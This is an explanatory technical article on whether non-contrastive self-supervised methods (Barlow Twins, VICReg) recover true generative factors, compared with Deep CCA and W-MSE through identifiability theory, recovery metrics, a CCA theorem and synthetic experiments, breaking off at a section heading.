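# Do Barlow Twins and VICReg recover the true generative factors? A comparison with canonical correlation methods

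## What recovering the factors means, and what each method optimises

Barlow Twins and VICReg each train a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder turns an observation, such as an image, into a vector of numbers called its representation. The training data are pairs of related observations called views, usually two copies of one photograph that have been cropped and recoloured at random. The encoder learns to give both views in a pair nearly the same vector. It could do this perfectly by giving every observation the same vector, but that vector would carry no information. This failure is called collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by pushing the representations of unrelated images apart. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which are non-contrastive, train only on related pairs and prevent collapse by keeping the output coordinates varied and uncorrelated.

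*Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) is named after the neuroscientist H. Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the brain recodes sensory input to remove redundancy. A few months later, *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) borrowed the idea of decorrelating outputs and added a separate term that keeps the variance of each output from falling too low. Both groups tested their encoders on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A linear classifier trained on either method's representations labelled 73.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.5% for a network trained on labels.

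Classification is a loose test, though, because an encoder could discard the position of the lamp and still tell a mug from a bowl. A stricter test is whether the representation contains the generative factors (also called latents), the unobserved variables, such as position or lighting, that produced the observation. The natural comparison is with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling published in 1936. It finds the directions in which two sets of measurements are most correlated. Deep CCA does this with neural encoders, and W-MSE has a closely related objective. Both force the outputs to be uncorrelated with unit variance. Barlow Twins and VICReg rely, at least in part, on soft penalties, loss terms that encourage such a property without guaranteeing it.

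### Two photographs of one mug

Suppose someone photographs a mug on a table, nudges the mug, moves the lamp a little and takes a second photograph. A short list of numbers describes the first scene: the mug's position, the angle of its handle, and the lamp's direction and brightness. We write $s$ for this list of factors and $s'$ for the list describing the second scene. The two lists are similar but not equal, and some factors may have changed more than others.

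The generator $g$ is the unknown function that turns the factors into pixels, so the first photograph is $x = g(s)$. The second is $x' = g'(s')$, where $g'$ may differ from $g$, for example because the second camera shoots in black and white. Two encoders, $f$ and $f'$, receive only the pixels and produce the representations $z = f(x)$ and $z' = f'(x')$. Many implementations use one encoder for both views. A view can also show only part of an object. *Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Andrew, Arora and colleagues, 2013) used the left and right halves of the same handwritten digit.

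Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, use this two-view model. They assume that the generators are injective, meaning that two different scenes never produce the same picture. No encoder could distinguish two scenes that did. For most of their experiments, they make pairs by adding independent random parts, $s = a + c$ and $s' = b + c$, where $c$ is common to both views and $a$ and $b$ are each private to one view. The two views correlate more strongly when the variance of $c$ is larger relative to that of the private parts.

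Recovery is judged by the composed map $h = f \circ g$, or $h(s) = f(g(s))$, which takes the true factors directly to the representation. An experimenter can check $h$ directly in a simulation, where $g$ and $s$ are known, but nobody can compute it in a real application, where neither is known. A perfect encoder would give $h(s) = s$. Each weaker notion of recovery specifies how far $h$ may differ from this identity map.

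### Why unpaired observations do not suffice

Take only two factors, the mug's position $s_1$ and the lamp's brightness $s_2$, and let them be independent standard Gaussian variables. Now define two new variables:

$$t_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is an orthogonal transformation, a rotation or reflection, so it preserves $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. The joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on that sum, so $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that takes $t_1$ and $t_2$, undoes the transformation and then applies $g$ would produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. Single photographs, however many, therefore give no reason to prefer position and brightness over two equal mixtures of them, even though an encoder that separates one pair mixes the other.

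Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond Gaussians to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. They first apply each factor's cumulative distribution function to make it uniform between 0 and 1, then apply the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function to make it a standard Gaussian. They mix these Gaussians with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, of which there are infinitely many, and then reverse the first two steps. The new variables have the same distribution as the original factors, but each one depends on all of the original factors.

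Hyvärinen and Pajunen had found the same kind of ambiguity two decades earlier, in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999). Independent component analysis aims to recover independent factors from mixtures of them, and they showed that it has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recounts one of their constructions, which takes any two random variables and builds a function of both that is independent of the first. If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could therefore be mistaken for a true factor.

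*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that when the generator is linear, the ambiguity of rotation disappears if the factors are non-Gaussian. Non-Gaussianity no longer resolves the ambiguity when the generator is nonlinear, because a nonlinear rescaling of each variable can give it any distribution.

Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and that real ones may have structure a method could exploit. However, they found little sign of such structure in their experiments. They trained more than 14,000 models across six methods and eight datasets, and random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not identify the good models without access to the true factors.

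Pairs of photographs provide evidence of how stable each feature of a scene is from one view to the next, which single photographs do not. With exact whitening and some assumptions about the factors, this evidence is enough to prove recovery up to rotation, but it does not always remove the rotation. If position and brightness are equally correlated across the two views, then $t_1$ and $t_2$ have the same correlations across views as $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the paired data are not enough to distinguish the two descriptions.

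### Four grades of recovery

Block recovery is the weakest grade. The encoder recovers a group of factors $s_B$ together, and the corresponding part of the representation is $\varphi(s_B)$, where $\varphi$ can be any invertible function. The mug's position and angle might form one group and the lamp settings another. The grade is valuable because the mug's part of the representation does not depend on the lamp settings. If the group contains all the factors, the requirement is very weak, since the photograph itself is already an invertible function of everything in the scene.

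Affine recovery requires $h(s) = As + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a fixed shift, so it rules out nonlinear distortion. The recovered factors may be stretched, sheared and mixed, but a linear regression can undo these changes exactly.

The next grade needs the notion of whitening. To whiten a vector is to transform it so that every coordinate has mean zero and variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. If the factors have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$, then $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}(s - \mu)$ is a whitened version of them. It is not the only one, because any rotation of a whitened vector is also white. Recovery up to rotation means

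$$h(s) = Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}(s - \mu),$$

with $Q$ an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection. Distances between whitened scenes survive intact, and only the choice of axes remains unknown. This is a smaller step up from affine recovery than it may look. If $h$ is affine and the representation is white, then $A\Sigma_s A^\top$ must equal the identity matrix, which forces $A$ to have the form $Q\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$. Anyone with an affine recovery can therefore get a recovery up to rotation by whitening the output afterwards.

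Separate recovery also fixes the axes, so each coordinate of the representation corresponds to one factor, up to the order of the coordinates and a one-dimensional rescaling of each. This is disentanglement in the strict sense, and matches the intuitive picture of "a position neuron and a brightness neuron". If the rescaling can be nonlinear, separate recovery does not imply affine recovery, so the grades are not strictly ordered.

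### What the scores measure

Experimenters who know the true factors usually report $R^2$. They fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from the representation, compute the share of that factor's variance that the regression explains, and average over the factors. With as many outputs as factors, an average of 100% means affine recovery. Rotating or stretching the representation does not change the score, so it cannot distinguish affine recovery from the two grades above it. $R^2$ can also understate how much information the representation contains about a factor. If one output equals the cube of a standard Gaussian factor, that output determines the factor exactly, but $R^2$ is only 60%.

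Averaging scores across factors creates a different problem, because it can hide the loss of a factor. With ten factors, an encoder that recovers nine perfectly and loses the tenth scores 90%, but an encoder that recovers all ten with a little noise in each can get the same score.

Principal angles distinguish these cases. Over a sample of $n$ scenes, each output coordinate is a vector of $n$ numbers. The output coordinates span a subspace, and so do the true factors. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. An angle of 0° means that the representation contains the corresponding factor direction exactly, and an angle of 90° means that the direction is missing. Like $R^2$, the angles are unchanged by any invertible linear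 map, so they also measure affine recovery. The largest angle shows how poorly the worst direction is recovered, which an average would obscure.

The table below gives the arithmetic for ten uncorrelated factors and ten outputs. In the first two rows, the tenth output is unrelated to the factors.

| What the encoder loses | Average R² | Lowest R² of any factor | Mean angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
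| One factor entirely | 90% | 0% | 9° | 90° |
| One equal mixture of all ten factors | 90% | 90% | 9° | 90° |
| A tenth of each factor's variance, to independent noise | 90% | 90% | 18.4° | 18.4° |

In the second row, a whole direction has been lost, but every factor still has an $R^2$ of 90%, so even a factor-by-factor list of $R^2$ values would not reveal the loss. The mean angle is not much help either, because it is lower in the two cases of outright loss than in the case of mild noise.

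Separate recovery needs a score that depends on the axes. Locatello and colleagues describe several, among them the DCI disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams (the letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). For each factor, a set of decision trees learns to predict its value from the representation, and the trees give every output coordinate an importance. These importances form a matrix $R$, with a row for each factor and a column for each coordinate. Dividing column $j$ by its total turns it into a probability distribution over factors, whose entropy is $H_j$. On a scale where the greatest possible entropy is 1, the score is

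$$\sum_j \rho_j\,(1 - H_j), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sum_i R_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}}.$$

DCI disentanglement is 1 when every coordinate matters for only one factor, and 0 when every coordinate matters equally for all of them. The mixtures $t_1$ and $t_2$ represent position and brightness with an $R^2$ of 100% and principal angles of 0°, but their DCI disentanglement would be about zero because each coordinate is equally useful for both factors.

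None of the three scores measures block recovery, so testing for it requires a nonlinear regression from the representation to the group. A high $R^2$ and white outputs are enough to show recovery up to rotation. Han and colleagues also use what they call the orbit distance, the average squared gap that remains between two representations after the best possible rotation. They apply it to pairs of trained encoders to check whether both reached the same solution.

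### The four losses in one notation

Suppose we have a batch of $n$ pairs and encoders with $d$ outputs. Let $\Sigma_z$ and $\Sigma_{z'}$ be the covariance matrices of the two representations, and let $\Gamma$ be their cross-covariance matrix, whose entry $\Gamma_{jk}$ is the covariance between output $j$ for the first view and output $k$ for the second.

**Deep CCA.** Classical CCA looks for one weighted sum of the measurements in each view such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting correlations, in descending order, are the canonical correlations. Whitening is built into the search for a practical reason, which *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates: multiply one measurement by a million and the largest raw covariance will shift towards it, though the relation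 between the views is the same as before. Andrew and colleagues replace the weighted sums with neural networks and maximise the total correlation,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k\!\left((\Sigma_z + rI)^{-1/2}\;\Gamma\;(\Sigma_{z'} + r'I)^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_k$ denotes the $k$-th singular value of the matrix in brackets. Apart from the small constants $r$ and $r'$, which keep the matrix inverses stable, this is the sum of the $d$ canonical correlations, so its ceiling is $d$. On the half-digits with 50 outputs, linear CCA reached 28.0 on test data and Deep CCA 39.7.

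$r$ and $r'$ have no standard default values. Andrew and colleagues tuned them on held-out data, together with a penalty on the size of the network's weights. They also got much better results from using the whole training set at every step than from small batches, because a sample's correlation cannot be written as a sum over individual examples. The objective includes the whitening, which is exact up to the constants $r$ and $r'$. The network's raw outputs need not be white, but a linear step afterwards whitens them.

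**W-MSE.** Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, whiten the outputs first and then compare them. With $\bar z$ for the batch mean, they compute $\tilde z = W(z - \bar z)$, where $W^\top W = \Sigma_z^{-1}$, do the same for the second view, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| \frac{\tilde z_i}{\|\tilde z_i\|} - \frac{\tilde z'_i}{\|\tilde z'_i\|} \right\|^2 .$$

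The loss has a single term, so there is no weight to set. Dividing by length makes the loss depend only on direction. Ermolov and colleagues also tried the plain squared distance $\|\tilde z_i - \tilde z'_i\|^2$, which *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) adopts too. That version is closely related to Deep CCA. Since both whitened views have total variance $d$, the expected squared distance equals $2d$ minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries of their cross-covariance matrix. Minimising the distance therefore maximises that diagonal sum. The sum of singular values in Deep CCA is the largest diagonal sum reachable by rotating the outputs. Two separate, flexible encoders can learn this rotation themselves, in which case the two methods have the same optimum.

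W-MSE's whitening is exact only within each sub-batch. To keep training stable, Ermolov and colleagues compute $W$ separately on sub-batches of just $2d$ vectors, so the dataset as a whole is only approximately white.

**Barlow Twins.** Here the loss depends on the cross-correlation matrix $P$, which is $\Gamma$ after dividing each entry by the standard deviations of the two outputs involved, $P_{jk} = \Gamma_{jk} / \sqrt{(\Sigma_z)_{jj}(\Sigma_{z'})_{kk}}$. With the published weight it is

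$$\sum_{j} (1 - P_{jj})^2 \;+\; 0.005 \sum_{j \neq k} P_{jk}^2 .$$

The diagonal term rewards each output for agreeing with its counterpart in the other view, and the off-diagonal term discourages different outputs from carrying the same information. When Zbontar and colleagues removed the off-diagonal term, ImageNet accuracy in a shorter training run fell from 71.4% to 57.3%. Removing the diagonal term instead reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level.

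Barlow Twins sets the off-diagonal weight to 0.005 for 8,192 outputs. The 8,191 off-diagonal entries in each row then have a combined weight of about 41, compared with 1 for the diagonal entry. With ten outputs, the combined weight is only 0.045, so this default from image classification gives a very different loss in a small simulation.

Zbontar and colleagues call their off-diagonal term "soft-whitening", in contrast to the hard whitening of W-MSE. Only the decorrelation is soft, because dividing by the standard deviations fixes the scale of each output exactly. The decorrelation is also indirect, because the penalty acts on correlations between the views. These equal the correlations within a view if the two views agree perfectly. Otherwise, the off-diagonal term can be zero while the outputs for a single view are still correlated with one another.

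**VICReg.** The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance, and there is a term for each. With the published weights of 25, 25 and 1, the loss is

$$\frac{25}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z_i - z'_i\|^2 \;+\; 25\,[v(z) + v(z')] \;+\; [c(z) + c(z')],$$

$$v(z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{(\Sigma_z)_{jj} + 0.0001}\right), \qquad c(z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \neq k} (\Sigma_z)_{jk}^2 .$$

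The squared distance term makes the outputs for the two views similar. The variance term $v$ is a hinge that penalises an output only when its standard deviation falls below 1. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance vanishes as the variance approaches zero, which is where a collapsing output most needs correcting. The covariance term $c$ acts within each view, so it targets whitening more directly than the Barlow Twins penalty does. But the variance and covariance terms are both soft penalties, so an output can shrink or duplicate another if the gain in agreement between the views outweighs the penalty, and a factor can then disappear from the representation.

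The balance between VICReg's three loss terms depends on how the agreement term is implemented. The published formula, which *Radial-VCReg* (2026) repeats, sums the squared differences between views over all $d$ outputs, while the pseudocode of Bardes and colleagues calls a standard function that also averages over the outputs. With the same three weights, the formula therefore makes the agreement term $d$ times as large, relative to the variance and covariance terms, as the pseudocode does.

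## A theorem for canonical correlation: recovery up to rotation

Deep CCA's loss is the easiest of the four to analyse because its value depends only on correlations between whitened outputs. Han and colleagues prove that, under five conditions, any pair of encoders that maximises it recovers the factors up to rotation once a linear step has whitened the outputs. The rotation may differ between the two encoders.

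Earlier guarantees for nonlinear CCA either applied only to a narrow form of generator or ensured recovery only up to an arbitrary invertible function. Much of the mathematics behind the stronger guarantee, recovery up to rotation, is old. Lancaster showed in 1958 that linear functions maximise the canonical correlations between Gaussian variables, and Eagleson extended this to other distributions in 1964. Han and colleagues, who presented their theorem at AISTATS in May 2026, extend these results to encoders that receive only the observations.

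### The five conditions

**Gaussian pairs.** The factors in the two views, $s$ and $s'$, must be jointly Gaussian. This is stronger than requiring each factor to be Gaussian, because the dependence between $s$ and $s'$ must be Gaussian too.

For jointly Gaussian factors, we get convenient coordinates by whitening both lists of factors and then rotating each list until the cross-covariance matrix between them is diagonal. Each coordinate of one view then correlates only with the matching coordinate of the other. These correlations, $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge \rho_d$, are the canonical correlations of the factors, and the theorem requires all of them to lie strictly between 0 and 1. From here on, $s_1, \dots, s_d$ are the canonical coordinates, each of which may mix physical factors such as position and brightness. Any Gaussian pair has the additive form of the previous section, with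 a common part and two private parts, when written in these coordinates, so we don't need to assume that form separately.

**Injective generators.** The generators need not be smooth or even continuous, as long as no two scenes share a picture.

**Rich encoders.** The encoders must be able to approximate any function of the observation that has finite variance, as closely as desired.

**Matching dimensions.** The representation must have exactly as many outputs as there are factors, so whoever trains the encoder has to know that number.

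**First-order dominance** requires the weakest canonical correlation to exceed the square of the strongest, $\rho_d > \rho_1^2$. This always holds if all the correlations are equal, because a number between 0 and 1 is larger than its square. Otherwise, the condition becomes harder to meet as the views become more alike. If the strongest correlation is 0.5, the others need only exceed 0.25, but if it is 0.99, they must exceed 0.9801. Pairs of photographs would violate the condition if the mug stayed almost still from one photograph to the other while the lamp moved freely.

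### Removing the generator from the problem

The first step of the proof rewrites each encoder as a function of the factors instead of the pixels. An encoder's output on a photograph, $f(x)$, equals $h(s) = f(g(s))$, so the variances, covariances and correlations are the same whether computed over photographs or over scenes. The encoder $f$ and the function $h$ therefore have the same score.

The reverse also holds, and this step of the proof needs the generator to be injective. Because no two scenes share a picture, any function of the factors can be written as a function of the picture that recovers the scene and then applies the original function to it. A rich enough class of encoders can approximate that function of the picture. Maximising over encoders therefore gives the same best score as maximising over all whitened functions of the factors, a problem that no longer involves the generator.

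The theorem can therefore allow any injective generator, because a sufficiently flexible encoder can undo the generator's effect on the joint distribution of the pair. It remains to find which whitened functions of $s$ and $s'$ correlate most strongly.

### What a nonlinear function costs

Any function of a standard Gaussian variable with finite variance is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. In normalised form, the first four are

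$$\psi_0(s) = 1, \quad \psi_1(s) = s, \quad \psi_2(s) = \frac{s^2-1}{\sqrt 2}, \quad \psi_3(s) = \frac{s^3-3s}{\sqrt 6}.$$

Apart from the constant, each has mean zero and variance one, and no two are correlated, so they effectively form a white coordinate system for functions.

They behave just as neatly across views. Suppose a factor has correlation $\rho$ between the two views. Then $s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where $e$ is an independent standard Gaussian. Squaring this and averaging over $e$ gives

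$$\mathbb{E}[\,s'^2 - 1 \mid s\,] = \rho^2 (s^2 - 1),$$

so the second-degree polynomial has correlation $\rho^2$ across the views. A formula that Mehler published in 1866 covers every degree: the polynomial of degree $n$ has correlation $\rho^n$ with its counterpart, and polynomials of different degrees have correlation zero.

With several factors, the basis functions are products that contain one polynomial for each canonical coordinate. The product with degrees $n_1, \dots, n_d$ has correlation

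$$\rho_1^{n_1}\rho_2^{n_2}\cdots\rho_d^{n_d}.$$

For instance, $s_1 s_2$ has correlation $\rho_1\rho_2$. Raising the degree in any factor lowers the correlation, since every $\rho_i$ is below 1. But a nonlinear function of a very stable factor can still have a higher correlation than a linear function of an unstable one.

### Why CCA keeps the largest correlations

Each output is a weighted sum of these basis functions. Put the weights for the first encoder in a matrix $A$, with a row for each output and a column for each basis function other than the constant, and do the same for the second encoder with a matrix $B$. Sort the columns by correlation, from largest to smallest, and put the correlations on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The cross-covariance between the outputs is then $A D B^\top$, and the CCA objective is the sum of its singular values. Because the basis functions are themselves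 white, the outputs are white exactly when

$$AA^\top = I, \qquad BB^\top = I.$$

The squared length of a column of $A$ measures how much of that basis function the $d$ outputs contain. These two equations imply that the squared lengths of the columns of $A$ add up to $d$ and that none exceeds 1, and the same holds for $B$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the objective is at most a weighted sum of the correlations in $D$, with weights determined by the column lengths of $A$ and $B$. This bound is largest when the columns for the $d$ largest correlations have length 1 and all other columns are zero.

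Under first-order dominance, those are the $d$ linear terms. Their correlations are $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_d$. Every other term has degree two or more, so its correlation is at most $\rho_1^2$, which is smaller than $\rho_d$. The maximum of the objective is therefore $\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_d$. Because $\rho_1^2$ is strictly smaller than $\rho_d$, putting any weight on a nonlinear term would lower the objective. At the maximum, the only nonzero part of $A$ is a square block of weights on the linear terms, and $AA^\top = I$ makes this block orthogonal. The outputs are therefore a rotation of the canonical coordinates, which are themselves a rotation of the whitened factors.

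### How a weak factor disappears

Han and colleagues give an example in which dominance fails. Its two factors have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, and the square of 0.9 is 0.81, well above 0.5. The table below ranks the first nine terms.

| Rank | Term | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_1$ | 0.900 |
| 2 | $s_1$, degree 2 | 0.810 |
| 3 | $s_1$, degree 3 | 0.729 |
| 4 | $s_1$, degree 4 | 0.656 |
| 5 | $s_1$, degree 5 | 0.590 |
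| 6 | $s_1$, degree 6 | 0.531 |
| 7 | $s_2$ | 0.500 |
| 8 | $s_1$, degree 7 | 0.478 |
| 9 | $s_1 s_2$ | 0.450 |

An encoder with two outputs scores 1.4 if it recovers both factors, but 1.71 if it outputs $s_1$ and the second-degree polynomial of $s_1$. The second output is then redundant because it is a function of $s_1$. Whitening does not prevent this because it rules out only correlation between outputs, not dependence, and a Gaussian variable is uncorrelated with its square. For the higher-scoring encoder, the $R^2$ is 100% for the first factor and zero for the second, and the largest principal angle is 90°.

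When the encoder has seven outputs, the second factor reappears and a linear regression can recover both factors, though five of the seven dimensions hold nonlinear functions of $s_1$. A more stable first factor increases the number of outputs needed. If the first factor's correlation were 0.99 and the second's still 0.5, the second factor would appear only with the 69th output. With enough outputs, every linear term enters, because the correlation of a polynomial shrinks towards zero as its degree grows.

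More data or a better optimiser would not help a two-output encoder here, because the optimal encoder loses $s_2$. The theorem's condition is necessary. Whenever $\rho_1^2 > \rho_d$, the second-degree term of $s_1$ displaces a linear term from the first $d$ places, so an optimal encoder with $d$ outputs always loses at least one direction. When $\rho_1^2 = \rho_d$, the linear solution is still optimal, but so are others.

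### The same ranking in slow feature analysis

Researchers had already met this problem in time series. Slow feature analysis looks for functions of a changing signal whose outputs are white and vary as slowly as possible. Two successive moments of the signal take the place of the two photographs. With the variance fixed at one, the average squared change from one sample to the next equals

$$2\,(1 - \text{correlation between successive samples}),$$

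so the slowest output is also the one most correlated with itself a moment later.

Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014), in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, analyse signals that are unknown nonlinear mixtures of independent sources, such as two pieces of music. They also begin by removing the generator from the problem, since the method gives the same outputs on the mixture as on the sources if the functions are unrestricted and the mixing is injective. They then prove that the optimal outputs are products of what they call harmonics, each of which depends on one source. For Gaussian sources, the harmonics are Hermite polynomials, and the first harmonic is the source itself.

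The ranking depends on a sum, whereas the CCA ranking depends on a product. If a Gaussian source with variance one has mean squared speed $K$, its $n$-th harmonic has mean squared speed $nK$, and the mean squared speeds of the factors in a product add up. If two sources have mean squared speeds 1 and 3.5, the second and third harmonics of the slower source have mean squared speeds 2 and 3, so both come before the faster source. All the sources come first only if the fastest has less than twice the mean squared speed of the slowest. This condition is the counterpart of first-order dominance, with doubling in place of squaring.

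Sprekeler and colleagues built a remedy into their algorithm, xSFA. It takes the slowest output as the first source and computes many nonlinear functions of it (20 in the experiments with two sources). It then subtracts from the data everything that correlates with those functions and finds the slowest remaining signal. They tested xSFA on pairs of audio excerpts, from Bartók string quartets in one set and popular music in another, mixing each pair with a spiral-shaped nonlinear function. With enough training data, xSFA recovered both sources with a correlation above 0.9 in more than 90% of pairs.

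However, removing sources one at a time lets an error in an early source contaminate the later ones. In a harder test with six artificial sources and 100,000 samples, only four of the six estimates passed 0.9. Deep CCA learns all its outputs together and has no comparable step for removing nonlinear copies, so it depends on dominance to keep them out.

### What whitening does, and why a rotation remains

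Whitening includes centring, unit variance and decorrelation, and the proof uses each for a different purpose. Centring removes the constant basis function. Unit variance fixes the scale. Without it there would be no maximum, because multiplying both encoders by 10 would multiply every covariance between them by 100, and the scale could be increased without limit.

Decorrelating the outputs prevents them from all encoding the same factor. Suppose the canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.85, which satisfy dominance. Recovering both factors gives a total of 1.75. If the outputs only had to have unit variance, both could equal $s_1$, and the singular values of their cross-covariance matrix would add up to 1.8. Maximizing the total would then favor duplicating $s_1$ over recovering the second factor. Full whitening rules this out because it limits the total weight on each basis function to one.

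In their main text, Han and colleagues call "explicit whitening or unit-variance regularization" strictly necessary, but the copying example shows that the two are not interchangeable. In their appendix, they make the narrower and better-supported claim that the covariance objective needs a normalisation equivalent to whitening. This can be a constraint on the encoders or, as in Deep CCA, part of the objective. The claim does not extend to every method, since contrastive methods have recovery guarantees under different assumptions.

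Neither whitening nor the CCA objective determines the rotation. Rotated white outputs are still white. Rotating the two encoders by orthogonal matrices $Q$ and $Q'$ changes their cross-covariance matrix from $C$ to $QCQ'^\top$, which has the same singular values, so the objective stays the same. Slow feature analysis avoids this ambiguity when its sources have different speeds, because it selects outputs in order from slowest to fastest.

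Under the theorem's conditions, optimal solutions differ only by a rotation, but this is not true of CCA in general. Suppose both views contain the same standard Gaussian variable $s$ and each encoder has one output. Then $s$ has correlation 1 with its counterpart, but so do $(s^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and any other nonconstant function of $s$ with finite variance. The linear function therefore scores no better than the others. The views must differ somewhat, because that variation makes nonlinear functions less correlated across views than linear ones.

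### Factors that are not Gaussian

The proof uses the Gaussian assumption to obtain a set of polynomials that are white within each view and correlate only with their own counterparts across views. Lancaster and Eagleson identified other distributions with such polynomials. Han and colleagues use them to sketch the same proof for four more families:

- gamma factors, with Laguerre polynomials;
- Poisson factors, which are counts, with Charlier polynomials;
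- negative binomial factors, also counts but more spread out, with Meixner polynomials;
- hypergeometric factors, which count successes in draws without replacement, with Hahn polynomials.

In each family, the first-degree polynomial is the factor minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, so recovery is still affine if CCA keeps only first-degree terms. Unlike the Gaussian theorem, the extension requires the factors to be independent of one another. It also requires a more general form of dominance, in which every linear term has a larger correlation, in absolute value, than every nonlinear term.

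The general form matters because the correlation of a degree-$n$ polynomial is not always $\rho^n$ outside the Gaussian case. Han and colleagues' experiments use gamma factors built from a common part with shape parameter 1 and private parts with shape parameter 2, so each factor has correlation 1/3 across the views. A short calculation with Laguerre polynomials gives the second-degree term a correlation of 1/6, where the Gaussian rule would give 1/9. This is still well below the linear terms' 1/3. But another factor with correlation 1/7 would satisfy the Gaussian inequality, since 1/7 exceeds 1/9, and still rank below the second-degree term.

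Outside these families, even the leading term may be nonlinear. Sprekeler and colleagues work out an idealised case in which a source is uniformly distributed between 0 and $L$ and its speed does not depend on its value. The harmonics are then cosines, and the first is $\sqrt{2}\cos(\pi s/L)$. It is strictly decreasing on this range, so it determines the source exactly, but it is not affine. A linear regression of the source on it would have an $R^2$ of 98.6%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for affine recovery with a little noise.

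### From the ideal optimum to a finite dataset

The theorem describes the optimum for an infinite supply of pairs. A second theorem by Han and colleagues connects it to finite data, using the Deep CCA objective with the small constant $r$ that stabilises the matrix inverses. As the number of pairs $n$ grows and $r$ shrinks towards zero, the trained encoders and the recovered factors converge to the ideal ones, up to rotation.

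The constant must shrink more slowly than the sampling error in the covariances. For a fixed encoder, this error typically falls like $n^{-1/2}$, so the constant Han and colleagues used in their experiments, $0.01\,n^{-1/4}$, shrinks slowly enough.

The second theorem relies heavily on its assumptions. Training must find encoders whose score comes arbitrarily close to the best possible one, which gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to do. The class of encoders must contain an exact maximiser, and the estimated covariances must converge uniformly over the class. Han and colleagues describe these as standard conditions for this kind of argument, but the last is hard to satisfy with encoders that can approximate any function, because they can find strong correlations in any finite sample by fitting its noise. A practical version would need a class large enough to undo the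 generator and small enough to avoid this overfitting. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it does not establish how many pairs are enough.

### What follows for Barlow Twins and VICReg

The theorem concerns encoders that maximise the CCA objective under exact whitening. Barlow Twins and VICReg have neither that objective nor that constraint. Han and colleagues nevertheless present their work as an explanation of why non-contrastive methods succeed. They conclude that whitening and unit-variance regularisers such as those in Barlow Twins "natively drive the recovery of ground-truth latent factors" when the factors are Gaussian or nearly so, which the theorem does not prove.

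The result also applies to one closely related method, the version of W-MSE that uses plain squared distance, exact whitening, and two separate, flexible encoders. It applies to the published W-MSE loss only by analogy.

The gap is wider for Barlow Twins. If the ideal CCA solution is rotated so that each output matches its counterpart in the other view, the off-diagonal penalty is zero and the loss is $\sum_i (1-\rho_i)^2$. This solution is a reasonable candidate for the minimum, but the theorem does not imply that it is the minimum. Because the penalty is soft, another encoder whose outputs overlap but agree better between the views might reach a lower loss. The penalty also does not constrain correlations within a single view, so it does not guarantee the equations $AA^\top = I$ and $BB^\top = I$, which the proof's budget argument needs. VICReg's soft penalties do not guarantee them either.

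No theorem supports the claim about nearly Gaussian factors either, since neither result bounds the error when the factors are only approximately Gaussian. Applying the theory to photographs would be even harder to justify, because nobody knows how many factors generate the images in ImageNet, or whether the strongest and weakest of them satisfy dominance.

A proof that assumes exact whitening does not show whether soft penalties also recover the factors, so this has to be tested experimentally. In Han and colleagues' own tests, Barlow Twins recovered the factors only partly and VICReg hardly at all.

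## Six methods compared on synthetic data and rendered images

Han and colleagues trained six methods with the same encoder architecture on data whose generative factors they knew. Deep CCA and W-MSE recovered the factors almost perfectly on both synthetic data and rendered images. Barlow Twins recovered them only partly. VICReg came last on the synthetic data and second to last on the images.

### The synthetic data

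In the main synthetic dataset, each scene has ten Gaussian factors, which have variance one and are uncorrelated within a view. The canonical correlations between the two views are evenly spaced from 0.3 to 0.5. The weakest, 0.3, exceeds the square of the strongest, 0.25, so the data narrowly satisfy first-order dominance. The views are only loosely related, since the value in one view explains 25% of the variance in the other along the most stable direction and 9% along the least stable.

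Han and colleagues also randomly rotate the factors of each view, so a canonical direction usually mixes all ten. An encoder that loses one direction therefore tends to lose a little of every factor.

Two separate generators, both approximately invertible neural networks, turn the factors into observations, and two separate encoders are trained to invert them. Each encoder has hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, three residual blocks (pairs of layers that add their input to their output) and ten outputs. Training takes about 100,000 steps and uses 1,024 new pairs at each step, so the encoders cannot memorise a finite dataset. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

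### The rendered images

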